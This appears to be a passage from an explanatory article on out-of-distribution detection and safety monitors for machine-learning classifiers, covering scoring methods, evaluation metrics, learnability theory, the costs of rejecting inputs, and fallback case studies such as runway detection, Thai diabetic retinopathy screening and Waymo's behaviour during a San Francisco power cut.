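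Adding more rules also blocks more suitable inputs. If each of ten independent rules wrongly rejects 1% of suitable inputs, together they reject 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Even together, the rules miss cases like the blocked vein, which none of them covers. The approach also requires inputs with measurable properties. For a chatbot, whose users can type anything, even a limit on topics is difficult to state as a rule that software can check.

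## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from data

Explicit rules cover only the properties that somebody has thought of and can measure. A detector instead learns from data what ordinary inputs look like and rejects those that look different, so its developers don't have to list every way an input could be unsuitable.

To build most detectors, developers choose a score, a formula that gives each input a number indicating how unfamiliar it is. They calculate the score for familiar inputs that the model did not see in training, and set a threshold that, say, 95% of these inputs pass. Once deployed, the detector rejects any input whose score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. This procedure requires no examples of OOD inputs. It determines what share of familiar inputs the detector will reject, here 5%, but not what share of OOD inputs it will catch.

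### Simple image statistics

A detector for images doesn't need a neural network. Developers can measure a few basic properties of every training image:

- Brightness is the average pixel value.
- Saturation is how far the colours are from grey.
- Entropy is how evenly the pixels spread over the possible brightness levels. If pₖ is the share of pixels at level k, the entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, which is 0 for a uniformly grey image and 8 for one that uses all 256 levels equally.
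- Edge density is the share of pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours.

For each of the four properties, the developers set a range that excludes the lowest 0.5% and the highest 0.5% of the training images. The detector rejects any image that falls outside at least one range. Each range excludes 1% of the training images, so together they exclude at most 4%.

This check needs little computing power, and an engineer can see which property caused a rejection. It should catch a covered lens, a picture taken at night, or fog thick enough to hide most edges. But the four numbers contain almost no information about what a picture shows. The photograph of the retina with a blocked vein, which passed all the explicit rules, would probably pass this check too.

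### Scores from the classifier's outputs

Detectors that take content into account usually rely on the classifier itself. Its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If f_c(x) is the logit of class c for input x, its probability is

p_c(x) = exp(f_c(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any label, and the detector rejects an input if its MSP is too low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed MSP as a simple way to find both wrong answers and OOD inputs. The intuition is that the classifier will spread probability over several labels if none of them fits well.

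Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves the MSP unchanged. The energy score also takes their overall level into account:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The energy is strongly negative when at least one logit is large, and it rises as the logits decrease. The detector rejects inputs whose energy is too high.

The table shows both scores for three images, with invented logits for a classifier that knows only aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

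| Image | Logits (aeroplane, cat, truck) | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | 1, 6, 2 | 0.976 | −6.02 |
| Blurred picture | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 0.506 | −2.18 |
| Faint scribble | −3, 2, −2 | 0.976 | −2.02 |

For the cat, the exponentials are 2.7, 403.4 and 7.4, which add up to 413.5. The MSP is therefore 403.4/413.5 = 0.976, and the energy is −log 413.5 = −6.02. If 95% of familiar images have an MSP of at least 0.80 and 95% have an energy of at most −4, both detectors accept the cat and reject the blurred picture at these thresholds. The scribble's logits are each 4 lower than the cat's, which gives it the same MSP but an energy 4 higher, so the MSP detector accepts it and the energy detector rejects it. Both detectors would accept a dog that produced the same logits as the cat.

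### Distance and density

Other scores use the network's features, which are the values in the layer just before the logits. The best known is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, relative to how much the features normally vary. If z is the input's feature vector, μ_c the average for class c and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together, the squared distance is

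d(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 1 and 16, and an input differs from the nearest class average by 3 in the first and 4 in the second. The squared distance is 3²/1 + 4²/16 = 9 + 1 = 10. The difference in the second feature is larger but adds much less to the squared distance, because that feature varies more among familiar inputs.

Density estimation uses a generative model instead of a classifier. Developers train the model on familiar data only, and it learns how probable different inputs are. An input's score is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density that the model assigns to it. This method has often worked badly, even though it seems the most direct because it models the distribution itself.

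### Measuring how well a detector works

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, if one kind of input is far more common than the other, a detector can score well by always guessing the common kind. If 99% of inputs are familiar, a detector that accepts every input is 99% accurate.

Researchers therefore usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose four familiar inputs have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and three OOD inputs have scores of 4, 5 and 7. The OOD input has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible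 pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83.

However, a deployed detector has only one threshold. The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR@95) is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. "Positive" here means "accepted as familiar", so a false positive is a missed OOD input rather than a false alarm.

A detector can have a good AUROC but a poor FPR@95. If the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an FPR@95 of about 43%. Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, so neither shows what fraction of a detector's alarms will be false when such inputs are rare.

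The result also depends on which OOD inputs the testers choose. Developers often tune a detector on one collection of outliers and then test it on more outliers from that collection. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, showed how much this inflates a detector's measured accuracy. They trained each detector on familiar images and one set of outliers, then measured how well it separated familiar images from a different set of outliers. They ran more than 10,000 experiments with different combinations of datasets, giving familiar images and outliers equal weight so that guessing would score 50%.

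One method, an ordinary neural network trained to tell the familiar images from the first set of outliers, did so almost perfectly, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on outliers from a third dataset. It had learned how two particular collections differ, which is much easier than learning what makes an image familiar. The best method on larger and more varied images was ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly alters each image before scoring it, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. A density model did worse than guessing in some settings. Measuring the pixel-by-pixel distance to the most similar training image did better on average than thresholding the softmax.

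*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) also kept its test data out of monitor development. It tested three monitors on 79 datasets, which included new classes, noise, corrupted images and adversarial attacks, and reported that they were no more accurate than a random monitor.

Developers have produced many new scores in the several years since these tests, but a detector's performance still depends heavily on the network it is used with. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network that differ only in how they were trained. Across 21 detection methods and eight OOD datasets, a version's accuracy on its ordinary task did not reliably predict how well it detected OOD inputs. Shafaei and colleagues had already found that several detectors worked better with an older network that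 classified images less accurately. A developer who retrains a model to improve it therefore needs to test its detector again.

### Why the scores can miss obvious outsiders

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better formulas will not solve the problem. Scores based on logits measure how uncertain the classifier is about which of its labels to choose. Scores based on features measure how far an input is from the training data in the features the classifier happened to learn. Neither measures the probability that the input came from another distribution.

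Training only encourages a classifier to learn features that help it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network to 95% accuracy on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks also fit dogs, so the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, even though the photographs contain plenty of information that distinguishes the two. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

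Scores based on logits can also fail when the features do differ, because the classifier may be uncertain about a familiar input or confident about an unfamiliar one. For example, many photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes in its standard version, show several objects and could correctly have more than one label. When Li and colleagues compared these ambiguous photographs with ones from classes outside the 1,000, the AUROC was only around 0.6. In another case, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

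Li and colleagues measured how common such failures are by testing 14 ImageNet models on three OOD datasets: photographs of other classes, textures, and plants and animals. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detectors accepted on average 66.5% of the OOD images with MSP and over 60% with each of the other three logit-based scores. The rate ranged from about 30% to 85%, depending on the model, score and dataset. The average includes some small, old networks, but even the largest model accepted 45% to 56% of the photographs of other classes.

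The same happened with text. BART, a language model, had learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on its usual test data. The detectors accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. For QNLI, a dataset adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, they accepted 83% to 88% according to the paper's results table, but above 92% according to its text.

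The SNLI result is less damaging than it looks. SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so this is a covariate shift, and BART may well have answered many of the accepted pairs correctly. Li and colleagues say that developers often want a model to cope with mild covariate shift rather than flag it. They also note that engineers design image classifiers to give the same answer when, for example, an object moves within the picture. The better a classifier does this, the less its output reveals about such changes.

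### Bigger models and other remedies

Li and colleagues found that larger models learn features that better distinguish OOD images from familiar ones, but that the improvement with size is slow. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which a real detector could not do, and treated its remaining error as error that no score based on those features could remove. With ViT-G/14, a very large network pre-trained on images from across the internet, this error, measured as 1 minus the AUROC, was still over 5% for photographs of other classes.

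Some of this error may be reducible, because the extra classifier could only draw a straight boundary through the features of one layer. A curved boundary or earlier layers might separate some of the remaining images. Real detectors did considerably worse than this classifier, partly because only a few features reveal a given kind of outlier, and nobody knows in advance which ones. When Li and colleagues used OOD images to pick the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that helped with one OOD dataset often made detection worse on another.

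Combining logits with features didn't consistently help either, and training on outliers helped mainly with similar outliers. Some researchers instead train several networks separately on the same task, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. But disagreement also reflects a shortage of training data. With enough familiar data, the networks should converge on the same answers, even though OOD inputs remain just as possible. Li and colleagues found that a related method, which estimates uncertainty about a network's parameters, got worse at detecting OOD inputs as they added training data.

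Generative models fail for a different reason. Let p_in(x) be the density of familiar inputs at x, p_out(x) the density of OOD inputs, and q, as before, the share of outside inputs. By Bayes' rule,

odds that x is OOD = q/(1 − q) · p_out(x)/p_in(x)

A generative model trained on familiar data estimates only p_in(x), and a more accurate estimate can make it a worse detector of OOD inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, even though −2 is almost certainly familiar. This model's AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of both curves, scores inputs by how far to the right they are and reaches 0.92.

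The density also depends on details that may be irrelevant. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is will make every dog look 100 times as unusual as every cat. Some researchers test whether an input is typical rather than probable, but they must then choose in what respect it should be typical. In practice, a diffusion model (a generative model that learns to remove noise from images) failed badly at detecting textures but did reasonably well with photographs of plants and animals.

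### When detection can be learned

These experiments leave open whether some other method could detect OOD inputs reliably after seeing only familiar data. Theorists study this by defining the risk of a detector as

risk = (1 − q) · (share of familiar inputs rejected) + q · (share of OOD inputs accepted)

Detection is learnable for a given collection of possible situations if a single algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk in every one of them, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The algorithm is trained on only a finite sample of familiar inputs.

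If the two distributions overlap, no detector can be perfect, because the same input could come from either. Fang and colleagues showed in 2022 that the problem remains even when the distributions don't overlap, at least for detectors of limited complexity. No fixed number of familiar examples is enough for every possible pair of non-overlapping distributions.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened this result by showing that detection is still not learnable in general, even without the limit on complexity and when the algorithm can keep asking for examples until it has enough. Any finite sample leaves gaps between the examples. The gaps could contain familiar inputs missing from the sample or OOD inputs, and the sample fits both possibilities equally well.

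These theorems require success in every situation the assumptions allow, including very contrived ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* notes that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable in some practical settings.

Garov and Chaudhuri get a positive result by assuming that every OOD input is more than a fixed distance τ from every possible familiar input. The detector can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, because none can be that close to a familiar one. It errs only by rejecting familiar inputs from regions the training sample has not covered, and these errors become rarer as the sample grows. If all familiar inputs also fit into a region of limited size, some fixed number of examples is always enough.

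The number of examples needed can be enormous when inputs have many dimensions. If familiar inputs lie on a line ten times as long as τ, ten evenly spaced examples are enough. A square with sides of that length needs roughly a hundred, and a cube roughly a thousand. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so no dataset could cover the space of such images this way unless real images occupy only a tiny part of it.

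The result also requires a measure of distance that separates familiar inputs from OOD ones. Pixel distance is a poor choice, because shifting a photograph slightly to one side can change most of its pixels. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network's features may provide the separation, but in Li and colleagues' experiment the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'. A developer can learn from the theorem what would make detection work, but not whether a particular network has learned features that meet the condition.

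### Judging a detector by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues found in their simulation that even a flawless OOD detector misses the model's errors on familiar inputs. They would therefore judge a detector by its recall, the share of the model's errors it catches, and its precision, the share of the inputs it rejects that the model gets wrong.

A rejection can be correct by one standard and wrong by the other. If a detector rejects an ordinary photograph of a cat that the model has labelled "truck", the rejection is a false alarm by the OOD standard but correct by the error standard. Ferreira and colleagues had already recorded the two results separately for this reason.

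Guérin and colleagues also checked whether OOD tests at least identify the best detector. They compared six detectors in each of 54 scenarios, using the datasets and networks from their simulation. The detectors included MSP, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which rejects an input if its features fall outside the ranges found in training. They used a statistical test to compare each pair of detectors across all the scenarios, first on OOD inputs and then on model errors, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs, so a developer who relied on the OOD test could have passed over the detector that caught the most errors.

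The error standard also suggests a simple improvement, which is to fit the detector only to training examples that the model gets right. Developers normally use all the training data, but the few examples that the model gets wrong tend to have unusual features, and a handful of them can considerably widen the ranges that the detector accepts. When Guérin and colleagues left them out, the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68.

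For detectors that need a threshold, Guérin and colleagues used the one that gave the best balance of precision and recall on the test data. A developer can't do this before deployment, because it requires knowing which inputs are OOD or which answers are wrong. The comparison between the two standards is still informative, but these detectors would probably do worse in practice.

The error standard also changes how serious Li and colleagues' examples are. A photograph with several objects is familiar, so a low MSP counts against the detector in an OOD test. But the model may well choose a label that the testers count as wrong, in which case rejecting the photograph is useful. Accepting an image-caption pair that BART answers correctly is also not a failure under the error standard. The dog that a network confidently calls a truck is a failure by both standards, because the answer is wrong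 and the score is too high for the detector to reject it. Developers should worry most about cases like this, which changing the standard does not prevent.

### Using more than one number

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cite Li and colleagues' criticism and trace part of the problem to the use of a single score. Any such score gives the same value to many different inputs. For example, a photograph has the same average brightness after its pixels are shuffled. Jaziri and colleagues prove that, for almost any score, at least two other distributions produce exactly the same spread of scores as the familiar data, so a detector that uses only this score can't tell any of these distributions apart.

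They also found this problem in practice when they tested common detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The detectors separated CIFAR-10 well from several kinds of OOD image. But the scores for butterflies, handwritten digits and altered CIFAR-10 images overlapped heavily, so a score could indicate that an image was unusual but not what kind of OOD image it was.

Their alternative, DISC, adds different amounts of noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and compares images along the way using several measures of similarity. This produces a list of numbers instead of one. In an example with a model trained on butterflies, a measure of structure detected images that were flipped or partly blacked out, while a measure of perceived similarity responded more strongly to CIFAR images. Jaziri and colleagues report that DISC matches or beats leading detectors on images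 and tabular data, and can also identify the type of OOD input.

DISC addresses the limits of a single number by using several measures of similarity, but it still depends on a generative model of familiar data. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet could often restore noisy pictures of textures it had never trained on. A detector that looks for poor reconstructions would miss those pictures, and it is unclear how much additional measures of similarity would help.

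Knowing the type of OOD input would be useful even if detection did not improve. A laboratory can rescan a blurred slide, but a new scan won't help if the slide shows a disease the model has no label for.

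## What happens to rejected inputs, and what rejection costs

When a check rejects an input, someone or something else still has to do the task, such as diagnosing a patient or landing an aircraft. The wider system's procedure for handling rejected inputs is called its fallback. Rejection helps only if the fallback handles these inputs better than the model would have and has enough capacity for all of them.

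### Measuring the benefit and the cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for any component that can reject a model's answers. If each input stands alone and every answer is either right or wrong, each measure is a share of all inputs:

- Safety gain is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
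- Residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- Availability cost is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor.

The general definitions also cover systems in which one answer affects what happens later. Designers score every moment of operation for safety and for progress on the task. Safety gain is the average improvement in future safety from the monitor, and availability cost is the average loss of progress. In this version, safety gain can be negative, because rejecting a good answer may lead to something worse.

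### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a model receives 10,000 inputs and 1% of them come from outside the tested population. A detector catches 95% of the outside inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the others.

| Origin of the input | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. Catching the last five outside inputs would raise this to 17%, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. Many real detectors do much worse than the one in this example. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a detector based on the maximum softmax probability caught only about a third of OOD images on average at a 5% false-alarm rate. If that detector were used in this example, about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

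The result changes slightly if we count the model's errors. Suppose, as in the first section's example, that the model gets 2% of inside inputs and 60% of outside inputs wrong, and that within each group the detector is equally likely to reject inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong. Without the detector, the model would make 258 errors. The detector stops about 67 of them and discards about 523 correct answers, so the safety gain is 0.7%, the residual hazard 1.9% and the availability cost 5.2%.

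### Coverage and selective risk

Another pair of measures describes the answers that users actually receive. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts and answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Both follow from the measures above:

coverage = 1 − safety gain − availability cost

selective risk = residual hazard / coverage

In the example, coverage is 94.1%, and the error rate among answers falls from 2.6% to 2.0%.

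A system can usually reduce its selective risk by answering fewer inputs. In 1970, Chow worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the relevant probabilities are known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this the risk-coverage trade-off and analysed it for models that learn from data.

If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, rejecting has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of error exceeds c. For example, if a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as a referral, c is 0.05, and the model should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. But a neural network's own probabilities can be badly wrong, especially for unfamiliar inputs.

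*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares this rule with two others that don't require a penalty for rejection. Developers can limit the selective risk and then answer as many inputs as possible, or they can fix a minimum coverage and then make the risk as low as possible. A regulator might limit risk by requiring an error rate below 2%, while a hospital whose specialists can see only 50 referred patients a day would need a minimum coverage. There may be no threshold that satisfies both requirements.

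The method in Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses labelled examples to choose which inputs to reject, so that the selective risk stays below a target with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that methods of this kind control the risk for a single target fixed in advance. A developer who tries 20 targets and keeps the most attractive result therefore can't rely on the stated probability.

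The guarantee also holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the labelled examples, so it no longer applies once a hospital buys a different scanner.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues measured these costs in an experiment on landing aircraft. A neural network detects the runway in a picture taken from the aircraft and draws a box around it. They counted a picture as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a false box. A box was correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered.

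The ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft on a normal approach. A normal approach meant, among other things, a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees to either side. Dario and colleagues kept only the 64% of the original training images that met the limits on position and attitude. They divided these 7,868 synthetic images of 27 runways between training and validation. They then tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some images from outside the ODD.

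Three monitors worked in series. An ODD monitor compared the aircraft's recorded position and attitude with the limits, but it could not check the weather because the dataset did not record it. An input monitor then checked the four simple image statistics from the previous section, such as brightness and edge density. After the network ran, an internal monitor checked the values in the network's last layer before the output. This monitor was of the Outside-the-Box type and was fitted only to correct detections.

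The table gives the results as percentages. The last two columns follow from the others by the formulas above.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 100 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 79.5 | 19.6 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 80.9 | 19.9 |
| Internal | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 89.4 | 18.1 |
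| ODD and internal | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 72.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 17.7 |

The three monitors together stopped nearly half of the errors, reducing accepted errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images. But they also rejected images in which the network had found the runway correctly, and these made up 31.1% of all images. Because the system gave answers for far fewer images, the error rate among its answers fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

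Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of images and stopped 9.7 percentage points of error. Rejecting the same share at random would have stopped 8.2. The internal monitor did much better than chance, stopping 4.0 points compared with 2.1 for random rejection. The input monitor stopped 4.1 points, compared with 3.9 for random rejection. Adding it to the other two rejected another 13% of all images without lowering the selective risk.

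This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is supposed to reject images from outside the stated conditions even when the network's output is correct. Some of the 31.1% therefore results from keeping to the ODD.

The input monitor was meant for damaged images, so Dario and colleagues also corrupted the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. On six of the 15 resulting sets, no errors remained because the monitor rejected every image in five sets and 99.8% of the images in the sixth, which had the mildest noise. The network still found the runway in 68% of the images in that sixth set.

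The monitor was much less sensitive to blur that imitates frosted glass. At medium strength, the network got 38.6% of these images wrong, and the monitor stopped less than a sixth of the errors. Under the strongest noise, the internal monitor caught only about 6% of the errors, probably because the noise disturbed the internal values it relied on.

Dario and colleagues think a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images, because such corruption is fairly rare in practice. They still conclude that the system would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

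### The cost to the whole system

Counting rejected images can greatly understate the downside of rejecting them. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of a car whose emergency brake depends on a pedestrian detector, with smoke, sun flare, sensor faults and other disturbances. In each simulation, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. A monitor braked the car if the image lost contrast or a detection appeared implausibly suddenly.

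The monitor scored well on individual images, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065, but a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If false alarms occurred independently in 6.5% of images, the first would come, on average, about 15 images into a 220-image run. In the simulations, the monitor cut the time the car spent moving by 80%. It prevented half of the collisions that would otherwise have ended about 15% of the runs.

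Rejection can also make a system less safe. In another experiment by Guerin and colleagues, a drone that has lost its position looks for somewhere to land, and a monitor checks each candidate area for roads and buildings. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when each candidate was judged separately, but about a third when the test considered where the drone would actually come down, because a rejected safe area might have been the only one available. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Guerin and colleagues criticise coverage and selective risk because neither measure can show that a wrong rejection has caused harm.

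### Choosing a fallback

Most studies of monitors don't cover what happens after the alarm, according to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024). It describes several possible fallbacks and where they can fail.

Human review is the most flexible option, because a person may recognise something the model has no label for. It requires enough qualified people with enough time. For example, handing control of a car to its driver is dangerous if the situation requires a fast reaction. Reviewers may also become careless if most alarms are false, so developers should test them with a realistic mix of cases.

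A second sensor can replace one that has failed, or provide more detail when the first sensor's data is unclear. Some sensors are too slow or use too much energy to run all the time but can help with occasional cases. The second sensor must not fail in the same conditions as the first. Two ordinary cameras, for example, would both fail in thick fog. A second sensor also won't help much when the input belongs to a class the model wasn't trained on.

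A conservative controller is a simpler program that takes over from the learned one. It might drive slowly and keep a large distance from everything. Engineers can analyse its rules more easily, but it still needs data on where obstacles are. If the rejected component was the only one that could recognise pedestrians, the simpler program may have no reliable data on where they are.

Whether a car can stop safely depends on where it is. Emergency braking can protect a pedestrian on a city street but cause a collision on a motorway. A car that stops without hitting anything can still block an ambulance, so developers have to test what happens when many vehicles stop at once.

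Some systems try to recover a usable answer instead of rejecting the input. They can remove haze from a picture and run the model again, or answer "vehicle" when the model can't distinguish between "car" and "truck". The repaired pictures are another population of inputs, so developers need to test the model on them too.

If all errors are equally serious, a short calculation shows how good a fallback has to be. The error rate for the whole system is

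system error = residual hazard + (1 − coverage) · (fallback's error rate on rejected inputs)

The fallback reduces total errors only if its error rate on the rejected inputs is lower than the model's would have been. The model's rate on those inputs is the safety gain divided by the share of inputs rejected. This is 67/590, or 11%, in the example with 10,000 inputs, and 0.097/0.408, or 24%, for the three runway monitors. Developers should measure the fallback's error rate on rejected inputs, because these may be unusually hard. For instance, a pathologist's accuracy on ordinary slides is weak evidence of how well she reads blurred ones.

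### Eye screening in Thailand

In Thailand, Google and the Ministry of Public Health tested a system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used it.

The system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) because they were not good enough to grade. Nurses had many patients to photograph and often worked in rooms with poor lighting. Patients whose photographs were rejected were referred to a specialist, which could mean another trip on another day. Some nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a photograph in which they could see no sign of disease.

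Before the trial, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist, who might still have been able to use part of a poor one. Under the new system, a patient with a poor photograph had to travel instead. The quality check shifted the extra work to the patient, which nobody could have learned from the model's accuracy alone.

Thailand also had only about 200 retinal specialists to take over rejected cases, and about 4.5 million people with diabetes. It aimed to screen 60% of these patients, or 2.7 million people, every year. If a fifth of them had ungradable photographs, rejection alone would produce 540,000 referrals a year, or 2,700 for each specialist. This estimate is rough, because the 21% refers to photographs rather than patients and better lighting might lower it.

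A later report, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, describes a larger study in the national screening programme. Of 7,651 eligible patients, 31.5% received referrals, for reasons including disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. To protect patients during the study, retina specialists also read every image, including those the system had accepted. A permanent service that worked this way would not save specialists much reading.

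### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights at major intersections. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped across the city, and that videos showed several in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds, and the power cut caused a sudden increase in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed responses, which added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups.

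A fallback can cope with average demand and still fail this way, because one cause can trigger many rejections at once. Suppose ten operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 40 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes for an operator. These figures are invented because Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or how long the cars waited.

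Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. The requests had worked in smaller power cuts, but the fleet had since grown. The company said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce the load on the operators, but it could also make the cars less safe if operators had often corrected the cars' plans. Waymo did not report how often they had done so.

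### Testing again on accepted inputs

An input check changes which inputs the model answers, so developers need to run the complete check on a representative test set and measure the model's errors only on the inputs that pass. They should also report coverage, the share of inputs that pass. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 gradable images from the Thai programme. These images are the right population for estimating errors among accepted photographs, but they can't be used to estimate how many photographs a clinic will have to retake or refer.

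The error rate can be higher on accepted inputs than on all inputs, so the test needs to be repeated on the accepted ones. In the runway experiment, the images that the input monitor accepted had a clearly higher error rate than the full set on five of the 15 corrupted sets. With light fog, for instance, the network got 24.2% of all images wrong but about 25.5% of the accepted ones, because the monitor had rejected a slightly larger share of the images the network got right than of those it got wrong.

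A quality check can also lower the overall error rate while reducing service for some users. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. The check rejects 40% of their photographs and 5% of everyone else's. The model errs on 12% of the cataract patients and 2% of the others, both before and after the check. The overall error rate still falls from 3.0% to 2.7%, because the model now answers for fewer of the cataract patients. Developers should therefore report coverage and errors separately for each group.

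The accepted part of the test set must also be large enough. The three runway monitors left about 1,310 of the 2,212 images, which widens the 95% confidence interval from about ±1.7 to ±2.1 percentage points, even if we treat the images as independent. Developers should choose the threshold on different data and repeat the test whenever they change the camera, model or threshold.

### Whether rejection wastes the model's ability to generalise

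A check that rejects every unfamiliar input can reject many that the model would have answered correctly, as with the brightened photographs in the first section. Li and colleagues say that changes in the distribution are normal in real use, as when a model is used in another hospital or city, or with speakers who have another accent. Yet they say researchers have become used to detecting such changes rather than building models that cope with them. If most inputs are slightly unfamiliar, a strict check will reject most of them.

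The objection is weakest for new classes. Rejecting the retinal photograph with the blocked vein, for example, would have wasted nothing. The objection is much stronger for mild changes in appearance, such as the faint noise that made the runway monitor reject almost everything.

Whether to reject the images with faint noise depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a rejection, as well as on how many right answers are discarded. The network was wrong on 32% of these images, so by Chow's rule, rejecting them all is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a rejection. That could easily be true for an aircraft whose crew can land by other means, but a program that sorts holiday photographs would do better to answer.

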